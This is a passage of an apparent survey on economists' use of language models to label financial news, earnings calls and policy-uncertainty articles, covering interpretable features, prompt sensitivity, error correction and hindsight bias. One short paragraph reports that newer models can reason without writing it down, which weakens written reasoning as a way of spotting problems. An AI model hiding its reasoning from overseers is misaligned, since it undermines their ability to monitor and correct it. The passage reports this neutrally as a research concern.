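They also compared the scores with their own judgement of which words made 30 financial sentences positive or negative. The rank correlation with one annotator's judgement was only 0.31, but it rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole phrases, which keeps the remaining text more grammatical. These correlations measure how plausible the explanations are. The deletion scores are faithful in the narrow sense that they record how the classifier responds to missing words, but how Llama 2 produces the embedding remains unexplained.

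### Labelled features or raw numbers

Gemma's labelled features offer a way to inspect part of the model's processing. Chen and colleagues trained one logistic regression on their 7,278 features and another on Gemma's final-layer embedding, whose numbers have no labels. They trained both on four years of Reuters alerts to predict whether a share would rise or fall, then tested them on the following year. Every day, they simulated buying the top 20% of companies and betting against the bottom 20%.

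| Input to the regression | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The labelled features did better on every measure, so making the inputs readable did not reduce accuracy here. But the practical difference is smaller than the gap between 5.22 and 3.67 suggests. When companies are weighted by size, the gap shrinks to 1.99 against 1.55, which suggests that much of the gain comes from small companies, whose shares are usually more expensive to trade. Predictions from the labelled features were right only about half a percentage point more often.

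The two regressions also used different layers. The autoencoder's features come from layer 20, and the ordinary embedding comes from the last layer, which is closest to the model's next-word prediction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the layer rather than the features. Running the regression on the raw numbers from layer 20 would separate the two effects.

The result for 50 features has another weakness. Chen and colleagues ranked the features once, by their average importance across all the training periods, and used the same 50 for every year, so the choice for the early test years drew on returns from later ones. The version with all 7,278 features does not have this problem.

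The labels give researchers a way to question the classifier. The ten most important features include some labelled Unemployment, GDP and Commodities, which is surprising for news about individual companies. The researchers suggest that such broad concepts matter to many firms, while each corporate topic matters to only a few. The features may also be broader than their labels imply, so that one labelled Unemployment responds to any news of cuts or decline. Reading the alerts that activate it most strongly would help show whether it does, a check that isn't possible with a single number from an ordinary embedding.

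### How complete an account of a model can be

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by identifying their components and how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If specialists with full access to their own companies' models do not expect a complete account soon, economists should treat a list of topic contributions as partial evidence.

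Lindsey also points out that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes their written reasoning less useful for spotting problems, which is a reason to keep examining their internals.

Researchers also disagree about whether autoencoders are the right tool. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most of a network's neurons, the individual units that make up its layers, are understandable without one. An autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the first, so studying it can mean studying the approximation instead of the network. The hypothesis does not directly refute the work on Gemma, because the residual stream is a running total passed between layers, not a set of neurons. But if the hypothesis is right, economists might be able to label a model's neurons instead and avoid the approximation.

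Another approach translates the internal state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the list from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the list harder to rebuild, so training favours informative ones. An economist could use this method to read what a model represents at the end of a headline without choosing 46 topics in advance, and the researchers have released trained versions for popular open models. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent sentence may be more persuasive than a number. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, and an economist would have to do the same.

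None of these methods works on a closed model. An economist could run the same headlines through Gemma and scan that instead, but the results would apply only to Gemma. The alternative is to label the headlines with an open model. Buckmann and Hill's evidence suggests that an open model can label the sentiment of short financial phrases with little loss of accuracy, but the loss may be greater when labelling a central bank's stance.

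## Stock headlines labelled by different models and prompts

Economists who use a closed model cannot examine or steer its features, so they need a way to use its labels without knowing what caused them. In *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) treat the model as a black box and ask what must be true of its output for a researcher's conclusions to hold, which depends on how the researcher uses the output.

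Researchers who use a model to predict an outcome, such as a share price, must avoid training leakage, because a model can reproduce an outcome that was in its training data instead of predicting it. If they use the model to measure something in the text, such as whether the news is good, and then put the measurement into a regression, they need a validation sample. This is a random subset of their own texts, labelled by the procedure they would use for all of them if time and money were no obstacle, which is usually careful reading by a person.

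### Forty-five versions of one regression

To show what can happen without a validation sample, Ludwig and colleagues used 2019 headlines from a public collection covering about 6,000 listed companies. Five OpenAI models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) each labelled every headline nine times as positive, negative or neutral news for the company, with a different prompt each time.

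The prompts differed in ways that most users would consider harmless. Two basic versions asked for the same information, one as blanks to fill in and the other as structured data. Four added a persona, such as an expert in finance or a trader at a successful Wall Street firm. The remaining three told the model to think carefully, to think step by step, or to explain its answer. Every prompt also asked for the magnitude of the news, from 0 to 1.

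The researchers ran the same regression on each of the 45 sets of labels to estimate how a share's return after a positive or negative headline differs from its return after a neutral one. The table shows how the estimates varied, in percentage points.

| Label and period | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 1 day | −0.22 | −2.48 | 0.08 |
| Positive, 5 days | 0.14 | −1.79 | 0.47 |
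| Positive, 10 days | 0.64 | −1.58 | 1.19 |
| Negative, 1 day | 0.86 | 0.09 | 3.47 |
| Negative, 5 days | 1.08 | −0.20 | 2.33 |
| Negative, 10 days | 1.16 | −0.13 | 2.51 |

The average ten-day return across all the headlines was 0.59%, so these differences are large. A researcher who tried only one model and one prompt would have reported one number from the range, and readers could not have known that another prompt reversed its sign.

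The signs look wrong, since the typical one-day estimate is negative for good news and positive for bad news. This is probably because the regression also lets a label's effect depend on the magnitude that the model reported. The estimates in the table would then describe headlines with a magnitude of zero, and news of no importance can hardly be good.

This may also exaggerate the spread. Suppose a positive headline adds −2 + 3 × magnitude to the return under one prompt and 0.5 × magnitude under another. For a headline with a magnitude of 0.8, both prompts imply an extra return of 0.4 points, but a table like this one would show −2 for one prompt and 0 for the other. Ludwig and colleagues compared the labels directly and showed that they did differ between prompts, but the predicted return at a typical magnitude would better show how much an economist's conclusion would change.

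Their second test doesn't have this problem, and its results were steadier. Four of the models labelled 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress by policy topic, again with various prompts. The researchers then estimated how the topic depended on the sponsor's party, the sponsor's voting record and the chamber where the bill began. In 12 of the 15 combinations of topic and characteristic, the middle 90% of the estimates all had the same sign, but their size still varied a great deal. For example, Democrats' bills were 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points more likely to be about health, depending on the model and prompt.

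### Models from seven developers

OpenAI's models probably share much of their training data, so comparing them may understate how much the choice of model matters. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. With identical prompts and the temperature set to zero, the models scored managers' answers to analysts on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and climate risk. The answers came from 1,946 earnings calls from 2024.

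The models agreed most on sentiment, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models, compared with 0.52 across all 13 measures. The researchers then related each model's scores to share returns around the call. Higher sentiment was associated with higher returns for every model, although the size of the effect varied by up to 60%. For climate risk, the estimates ranged from −0.4 to 0.2, and only the one based on Alibaba's Qwen was statistically significant.

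The stable sign for sentiment supports the suspicion that the regression exaggerated the instability in the headline experiment. Managers' answers are also much longer than headlines, averaging about 3,900 words per call, so they give a model far more evidence.

Some disagreements came from different interpretations of the measure. In a November 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Qwen also mentioned the tariffs in its written justification but gave a score of 0.00.

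A precise rule for another measure made the results worse. Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. The average correlation was 0.23, the lowest of all. The models had made up the word counts, which ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. Substituting the true counts raised the correlation to 0.47. Arithmetic of this kind is better left to an ordinary program.

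The models' stated confidence didn't help identify unreliable scores. When the researchers kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence labels would therefore probably miss many disputed ones.

Averaging the seven models gave reliable rankings of the calls for 10 of the 13 measures. Reliability here means only that other models would give similar scores, so the average could still be wrong if all seven misread the same kind of sentence. Even for sentiment, the average score had a correlation of only 0.29 with Loughran and McDonald's word list, and there were no human labels to show which was more accurate. Using newer and larger models reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

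### Labels that change between runs

The same model and prompt can also produce different labels when run again. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each. They set the temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness. The table shows the results for six of the models. They counted an invalid answer, such as "neutral", as a disagreement.

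| Model | Articles with the same label in all five runs |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 76.2% |

When GPT-4o labelled an article inconsistently, usually only one of its five labels differed from the rest. The full distribution implies that two runs would disagree on about 3.5% of the articles. This is much less worrying than the spread Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found in GPT-4o's ratings of one review, partly because a small change in a score often leaves a label unchanged. The task was also fairly easy, because the sample contained only articles that a news service had already marked as positive or negative.

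If the variation is random, a researcher can reduce it by running the model several times and taking the most common label. This doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. Agreement with the news service's labels ranged from 76% to 88%, and some small models agreed more often than larger ones from the same developer. This agreement is a weak test of accuracy, because the service assigns its labels by looking for keywords in titles and subtitles.

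Changes to the model itself are harder to remove by averaging. Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. A researcher who labels half the headlines in March and the rest in June could mistake such a change for a shift in the news.

### Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate

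A regression based on highly accurate labels can still be wrong, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a researcher has one headline for each of 1,000 small firms and 1,000 large firms, and wants to know whether small firms get less good news. The correct answer is no, because half of the headlines in each group are good news and half are bad.

Two classifiers each mislabel 200 of the 2,000 headlines, so both are 90% accurate. The "even" classifier makes 100 mistakes in each group, half of them on good news and half on bad. The "lopsided" classifier labels 200 good-news headlines about small firms as bad and gets everything else right.

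| | Truth | Even classifier | Lopsided classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms labelled good news | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Large firms labelled good news | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |

The lopsided classifier produces a false gap of 20 percentage points. A real model could easily make such errors. If it labelled "Operating loss narrowed" as bad news, most of its mistakes would involve companies losing money, many of which are small.

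Ludwig and colleagues express the problem as a formula, which econometricians have known in some form for decades:

naive coefficient = true coefficient + error coefficient

The naive coefficient comes from regressing the model's labels on a characteristic, such as firm size, and the error coefficient comes from regressing the model's errors on the same characteristic. If the errors are unrelated to the characteristic, the error coefficient is zero and the naive coefficient is right on average.

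Accuracy limits how large the bias can be. With 1,000 firms in each group, one wrong label can change the gap by at most 0.1 points, so 200 wrong labels can change it by at most 20 points. The researcher would need 99.5% accuracy to be sure that the bias is no larger than one point. The differences between Democrats' and Republicans' bills were often smaller than one point, so even a model with 99% accuracy could create or hide them.

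Evenly spread errors can still bias an estimate when the researcher uses the labels to explain returns, rather than using firm size to explain the labels. Suppose good news raises a share's price by 1% and bad news lowers it by 1%, whatever the size of the firm. The true difference in returns is then 2 percentage points. Among the 1,000 headlines that the even classifier labels good, 100 are actually bad, so the average return is 0.8%. The average for those it labels bad is −0.8%, so the estimated difference shrinks to 1.6 points.

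With the lopsided classifier, all 800 headlines labelled good are good, and their average return is 1%. The 1,200 labelled bad include 200 good ones, so their average return is −0.67%. The estimated difference is 1.67 percentage points, slightly closer to the truth than the even classifier's estimate. The lopsided classifier is therefore slightly better for explaining returns, although it was much worse for comparing small and large firms, and this could not have been inferred from either accuracy figure.

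### Subtracting the error

A validation sample lets the researcher estimate the error coefficient. The correction has four steps:

1. The researcher draws a random sample of the texts and labels it by the trusted procedure.
2. On the remaining texts, the researcher regresses the model's labels on the characteristic of interest, which gives the naive coefficient.
3. In the validation sample, the researcher subtracts the trusted label from the model's label for each text, and regresses these errors on the same characteristic.
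4. The researcher subtracts the error coefficient from the naive coefficient.

corrected coefficient = naive coefficient − error coefficient

Equation 14 in the December 2025 version of the paper has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the text below it describes a subtraction, the appendix has a minus sign, and the formula for the naive coefficient requires one.

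The lopsided classifier shows how much the sign matters. A good-news label is 1 and a bad-news label is 0. The classifier labels 30% of small firms and 50% of large firms as having good news, so the naive coefficient for being small is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The researcher reads 200 headlines, 100 from each group. On average, 20 of the 100 small firms will have good news that the classifier labelled bad, and each of these errors is 0 − 1 = −1. The average error is therefore −0.20 for small firms and 0 for large ones, so the error coefficient is −0.20.

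The corrected coefficient is −0.20 − (−0.20) = 0, the right answer. With the plus sign, it would be −0.40, twice the original bias.

The sample will probably not contain exactly 20 errors. If it contains 17, the corrected coefficient is −0.03. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is about 4.6 percentage points. Reading the same 200 headlines and ignoring the model would give a standard error of about 7.1 points. To match the corrected estimate's precision without the model, the researcher would have to read about 470 headlines, so the model's labels are useful even though a fifth of those for small firms are wrong.

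The benefit disappears if the model is too inaccurate. The correction replaces uncertainty about the labels with uncertainty about the errors, so it helps only if the errors vary less than the labels. With two equally common labels and evenly spread errors, the model must be right more than about 75% of the time for this version of the correction to improve on the human labels alone.

A different correction is needed when the label is the explanatory variable. A regression coefficient is a ratio, and Ludwig and colleagues correct its numerator and denominator separately. In the returns example, good news is labelled 1 and bad news −1. The numerator is the average of label times return, which is 1 with the true labels and 0.8 with the even classifier's labels. The average of error times return in the validation sample would be about −0.2, and subtracting it restores the numerator to 1. The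 denominator, the average squared label, is 1 either way, so the corrected coefficient is 1, which means that returns differ by two points between good and bad news.

Other researchers have developed the same idea for different situations. Ludwig and colleagues trace it to econometric work from the 1990s on survey errors. They also cite *prediction-powered inference*, a 2023 method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that covers averages and other statistics as well as regressions. *Design-based supervised learning*, a method by Egami and colleagues, lets researchers give some texts a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know those chances. This helps with rare categories, such as the hawkish pressure on the Fed that Baretti and colleagues oversampled. Carlson and Dell (2025) treat the trusted labels of unread texts as missing data, which connects the problem to a large literature.

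### Simulations with Congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the Congressional bills because human annotators, who had trained for an academic quarter, had already labelled all of them. The researchers could therefore calculate the regression coefficient from the human labels and check how close other estimates came to it.

They drew 5,000 of the 10,000 bills at random, calculated the naive coefficient from a model's labels, and then revealed the human labels for 250 bills to calculate the corrected one. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, sponsor or chamber characteristic, model and prompt. One test was coverage, the share of repetitions in which a 95% confidence interval contained the coefficient based on human labels, which would ideally be 95%. The table shows the median combination and a bad one, at the 5th percentile.

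| Model | Naive, median | Naive, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The naive method often worked quite well with GPT-4o, but a researcher with only the model's labels could not have known whether it had worked in a particular regression. GPT-5-nano did worse than GPT-4o despite being newer, so choosing the more recent model would not have been a safe rule. After the correction, the choice of labelling model hardly mattered.

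Median coverage fell to about 90% with 125 human labels, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow. It rose to about 94% with 500 labels. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone for validation samples of up to 500 bills. At 1,250 bills the two were about equally precise, because the human labels already provided most of the information needed.

These conditions are favourable because the validation labels came from the same annotators as the target and the sample was random. A tired researcher who labels 250 headlines in an afternoon, perhaps after seeing the model's answers, may not do as well.

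### Limits of the correction

The correction moves an estimate towards the one that the human labels would have given. If the readers judge small firms too harshly, the corrected estimate will have the same bias. Readers also have more room to disagree about how to label financial headlines than about the topics of bills.

The correction also adjusts only the average and leaves individual labels unchanged. In the example, 200 small firms with good news still have bad-news labels afterward. The researcher knows roughly how many there are but can identify only those in the validation sample. This is enough to study whether small firms get less good news, but it doesn't help a fund that sells a particular company's shares because of its label.

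The error estimate applies only to the texts from which the researcher drew the sample. A public benchmark cannot replace it, because a model may make different mistakes on another collection. The estimate also may not hold for headlines from a later year or for labels from an updated version of the model.

Within those limits, the correction makes it harder to get a desired result by trying many prompts. Without it, a researcher with 45 sets of labels could report whichever one supported a favourite theory. The 45 corrected results are all estimates of the same number, but they will still differ by chance, so choosing among them after seeing the results would remain a problem, though a smaller one.

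Ludwig and colleagues reject several ways to avoid collecting human labels. One is to treat two prompts or two models as independent measurements and use one to correct the other. This fails because models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes. Another is to define sentiment as the label GPT-4o gives with a certain prompt. The regression is then correct by definition, but it describes GPT-4o's output. If 60% of prompts gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, an economist would have learned very little about the news.

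### Labels that depend on hindsight

On 28 July 2020, a headline reported that shares in Kodak had tripled after the company received a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. In an example from *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), a language model labelled this good news for the share price with a confidence of 1.0, and the shares rose another 318% the next day. The model could have based its label on either the news of the loan or a memory of the next day's rise.

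Training leakage of this kind clearly undermines a test of forecasting, but it can also affect ordinary labelling. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) suggests asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The analyst would still identify the same company in a headline, but might label the sentiment differently. A model trained only on texts up to 2007 might call an article about the housing market optimistic, while one that has also been trained on texts about the 2008 crash might call it negative. General knowledge of the crash is enough to cause this, even if the model has never seen that article.

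Errors from hindsight are especially harmful in a regression on returns. If a model labels ambiguous headlines positive because its training data showed that the shares rose, its labels will seem to predict returns even if the headlines contain no useful information. This could affect all five models in the headline experiment, because their training data extend beyond 2019. A validation sample can reveal the problem if its readers do not remember the outcomes. Few people remember what most small companies' shares did in 2019, but many would recognise the Kodak story.

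### What models remember

Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage by asking GPT-4o to complete 10,000 headlines from 2019, given the first half of each headline, the company's name and the date. It reproduced 60 exactly. One was about an analyst firm raising its price target for the games company Activision Blizzard to 62, a number that would be hard to guess. When told to use only information available on the headline's date, the model reproduced 73. The test probably misses most leakage, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

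The researchers also report that GPT-4o predicted with 91.2% accuracy, from short descriptions, whether bills would pass the House of Representatives. They attribute this to leakage, but the figure is weak evidence of it. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% of the time. GPT-4o identified about 20% of the bills that passed and wrongly predicted that 3% of the others would pass. That is better than guessing, but possibly only because some descriptions made their bills sound more likely to pass. The 344 bill descriptions that GPT-4o completed word for word are stronger evidence that the bills were in its training data.

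Economic statistics seem easier to recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could give exact levels of the S&P 500 share index for some dates before its training cutoff in October 2023, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and the training cutoff. For quarters after the training cutoff, accuracy was 40%, but only a handful were available.

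Instructions to ignore the future may fail partly because models recall dates too imprecisely to reliably leave out information that was not yet public. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the release dates of economic data approximately but were sometimes wrong by several days.

Newer models have the same weakness. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI systems that choose investments, tested whether models could recall the returns of different types of assets when given only a date. Every model recalled returns from before its training cutoff but hardly any from after it.

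### Testing whether recall affects the results

A model's ability to recall an outcome does not prove that it used the memory when it labelled a headline. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that connects the two. The researcher first asks the model whether a share rose or fell on a certain date, without showing it the news, and uses the probability of its answer as a measure of recall. In simplified form, the researcher then estimates

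return = a + b × label + c × recall + d × (label × recall)

If the label predicts returns only because the model understands the headline, it should predict them about equally well whether or not the model recalls the outcome, and d should be close to zero. A positive d means the label predicts returns better when recall is stronger, which suggests that memory contributes to the prediction. The test requires only the model's probabilities, not access to the training data.

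However, the events that models have memorized best are often dramatic ones like Kodak's, with clear headlines and large price movements. Labels might predict returns better for these events even without memorization. Comparing events of similar size, or adding the size of past price movements to the regression, would reduce this problem.

A researcher can also hide the information that could trigger the memory, by replacing the company's name with "the company" and removing dates and places, and then check whether the labels change. This works only if the model cannot infer what was removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, then gave it to GPT-4o. The transcript still mentioned a retail division and design centres, and the model correctly identified the company, quarter and year. It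 also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A headline contains fewer clues, but a few words can be enough to identify a famous event.

In *MemTrial*, hiding the date alone did not remove GPT-4.1-mini's advantage in the period before its cutoff. With dates hidden, the basic portfolio it chose beat an equal split between assets by 0.13 percentage points a month in that period, and trailed the equal split by 0.10 points afterwards. Market conditions may also have differed between the two periods, so memory may not explain all of the change.

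Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite research in which masking company names in headlines improved forecasts, even for the period that the training data covered. With the name visible, a model may rely too much on what it learned about the company in training and too little on the news. If masking changes the labels, this shows that the name matters, but not whether the model had memorised the outcome or was applying a general view of the company.

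### Using later texts or older models

The most convincing solution is to use texts that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights, because a text published after the weights cannot have influenced them. A closed model's stated cutoff is less reliable, since the provider may continue to train it without saying so. Confidential documents can also work if the researcher can be sure that nobody ever published them.

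*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses a live version of this approach, collecting models' estimates of American economic indicators before the official figures come out, so no model can have seen the answers.

But new texts accumulate slowly. If a model's labels correctly predict the direction of a share price 55% of the time, 100 headlines are not enough to distinguish this from guessing, because the standard error is five percentage points. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn against using a small set of recent texts to justify conclusions about a much longer earlier period. Recent texts are also useless for historical questions, such as how newspapers described banks before the 2008 crisis.

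Researchers can train a model only on texts up to a certain date, with a separate version for each year if necessary. If all the dates are right, the training data cannot contain information about later events. But there is less old text to train on, and few researchers can afford to train large models, so the labels may be less accurate. Researchers could check for hindsight by labelling the same headlines with a dated model and a modern one, then examining the cases where the labels differ. If the modern model's labels fit later returns better but agree with human readers no more often, hindsight is a likely explanation.

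Ludwig and colleagues show that a random sample can measure how accurately a model labels a fixed collection of headlines, such as one from 2019, whatever the model remembers. The estimate is right on average because the sample represents remembered and unfamiliar headlines in their true proportions. The sample does not prevent recall, so it does not show how well the model would label next month's headlines, which it cannot remember.

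It is still uncertain how much recall changes labels in practice. Boustanifar and Mansouri could test for its effect because the training cutoffs of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models fell in the middle of the year they studied. If knowledge of later events strongly affected the scores, each model's scores should have moved closer to or further from the others' after its cutoff. The average distance did not change for Alibaba's model and rose by 0.02 for DeepSeek's, compared with a typical distance of 0.46. These results suggest that recall had little effect on scores for long transcripts when the models were told to use only the text. But memory could have affected a model's scores without changing their distance from the others', and a short, ambiguous headline leaves more room for memory to influence the label.

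## A policy uncertainty index trained on human audits

A few hundred trusted labels are enough to correct a regression, and with several thousand a researcher can also train a classifier to imitate the people who assigned them. The Economic Policy Uncertainty index, one of the best-known economic measures built from newspapers, comes with several thousand such labels. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, designed the index to track how much newspapers write about who will make economic policy, what they will decide and what the effects will be. Companies including Bloomberg and Reuters distribute it to banks, hedge funds and businesses.

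### Three groups of words

An article counts towards the index if it contains at least one term from each group:

- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. For each month since January 1985, Baker and colleagues calculate the share of matching articles in each of ten large American newspapers. They divide each share by that newspaper's standard deviation, so that a newspaper with large swings does not dominate. Then they average the ten results for each month and rescale the monthly averages to a mean of 100 from 1985 to 2009.

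Suppose 50 of a newspaper's 5,000 articles match in one month, a share of 1%, and the standard deviation of the paper's monthly share is 0.2 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.2 gives the paper a value of 5 for that month. If the average across the ten papers is 4, and the average from 1985 to 2009 is 2.5, the index is 4 / 2.5 × 100, or 160.

The index jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and during the 2011 dispute over the government's debt ceiling. It showed no large spike during the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996. The researchers found more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty. The shutdowns may have worried few businesses, or journalists may have described the worry in other words. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) points out that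 "it remains unclear" expresses uncertainty just as well, but the keyword rule ignores it.

### What the auditors read

To choose the policy terms and test the rule, Baker and colleagues had University of Chicago students read 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012. The students trained with a 65-page guide and met the researchers weekly to discuss difficult cases. They marked an article as positive if it was about policy-related economic uncertainty, "even if only to a limited extent". An article that mentioned policy in one passage and economic uncertainty in another, without connecting them, did not qualify.

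The researchers then tried about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate policy terms and kept the one with the lowest combined rate of false alarms and misses. They excluded "tax" because it produced too many false alarms, such as an article about taxable and tax-exempt bonds. The keyword rule was therefore also fitted to the audits, but anyone can read the terms it uses. Later users have changed the list. For example, *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* (2025) uses a version that includes "tax", "budget" and "policy".

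Every audited article contained an economy word and an uncertainty word. Only 0.5% of the newspapers' articles do, so a random sample would have wasted almost all of the students' time. But the audit sample excludes relevant articles that say "unclear" instead of "uncertain", so it cannot show how many of them the index misses, and any recall figure from the audit leaves them out.

### Training models on the audit labels

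In *Narratives to Numbers*, revised in October 2026, Ethan Hartley of the University of Hawaii fine-tuned language models on the auditors' labels. Removing duplicates and articles without recoverable text left 10,393 articles, which Hartley divided in two ways. The random split had 7,275 articles for training, 2,078 for choosing settings and 1,040 for testing. The temporal split kept all 818 articles from 2006 to 2012 for testing, so the models could not learn from labels on other articles about the same events. (They had still read text from after 2012 in their original training, so this does not rule out hindsight.)

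The main model was Longformer, a fairly small open model designed for long documents. It read up to 2,048 tokens of each article and estimated the probability that an auditor would mark the article as positive. Its recall was 82% on the random test set, compared with 45% for the keyword rule on the full audit.

The improvement may be smaller for recent newspapers. Keith and colleagues measured 69% recall for the keyword rule on audited articles from 2007 to 2012. They used 13 policy terms, including variants such as "congressional", while Hartley lists only the six basic terms and tested them on articles going back to 1900. Either difference could explain the gap between 45% and 69%. The table compares results for roughly the same recent years, although the test articles are not identical.

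| Classifier | Study | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Keith and colleagues | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Keith and colleagues | 76% | 69% | 72% |
| Longformer | *Narratives to Numbers* | 80% | 71% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Narratives to Numbers* | 82% | 75% | 79% |

The logistic regression gives each word one weight, which a reader can look up. A model that nobody can interpret was four to six points more accurate. Accuracy may not rise much further, because two auditors who read the same article agreed only 80% of the time.

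Prompted models did worse on the same audit. In *Beyond Keywords*, Trust (2026) gave five open models a prompt based on the auditors' guide. The best, Mistral-24B, matched 71% of the human labels, compared with 76% for a small BERT model trained on those labels. A majority vote among the five matched only 55%, less than the 59% that always answering "no" would match. Trust reports identical results for two Qwen models of different sizes, so there may be a mistake in the data behind the vote. Even so, a researcher who has thousands of human labels seems to do better by training a model on them than by describing the task in a prompt.

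Most indices have no labels from human audits. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) replaced the keywords in a geopolitical risk index with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of about 5 million newspaper articles.

### Scores and human certainty

Hartley tests whether Longformer's scores mirror human judgement, rather than how the model reaches them. The auditors had recorded how certain they were of each label. If the model has learned what they were looking for, its scores should be close to 0 or 1 for articles they found clear and closer to 0.5 for those they found doubtful. The scores followed this pattern, and the model also made more errors on the doubtful articles.

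| Auditor's certainty | Test articles | Keyword rule wrong | Longformer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 184 | 42% | 37% |
| Certain | 546 | 38% | 18% |

The keyword rule does almost as badly on clear articles as on doubtful ones. Any reader may see that a long report about businesses waiting for a tariff decision is about policy uncertainty, but the rule misses it if none of the policy terms appears. Longformer improves on the rule mostly in clear articles like this, where an error is hardest to excuse.

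Part of the fall from 37% to 18% probably comes from errors in the auditors' labels, which are more likely when the auditors are unsure. If a perfect reader disagreed with 25% of the labels auditors were unsure about and 5% of those they were certain about, its measured error rate would fall from 25% to 5%, even though it made no real errors in either group.

The pattern also gives little evidence of how the model works. Articles that mention uncertain legislation in every paragraph are easy to classify, both for a careful student and for a program that only counts words, so the model and a person can find the same articles easy without reasoning the same way.

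Agreement with human certainty differs from calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the articles with scores near 0.7 are positive. Calibration would be more useful on a new collection, where no auditor has recorded any certainty. If the errors cluster around 0.5 there too, people could read just the articles with scores in that range and leave the rest to the model. Longformer's score may work better for this than the stated confidence that Boustanifar and Mansouri tested, because training fitted it to human labels. Checking this would still require labeling a sample from the new collection.

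### Comparing whole series

Baker and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between their keyword index and one built from the student auditors' labels, in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012. Part of this correlation comes from a factor that the two series share. For each quarter, they calculated the share of audited articles that the students marked as positive and the share that the keyword rule marked as positive. They then multiplied both by the share of all articles that contained an economy word and an uncertainty word.

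In an invented example, the auditors' positive share rises from 45% to 50% between two quarters, while the keyword rule's falls from 50% to 45%. The share of articles with both kinds of word doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. The human series then rises from 0.18% to 0.40% and the keyword series from 0.20% to 0.36%, even though the positive shares moved in opposite directions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison relies on the computer's count of these words.

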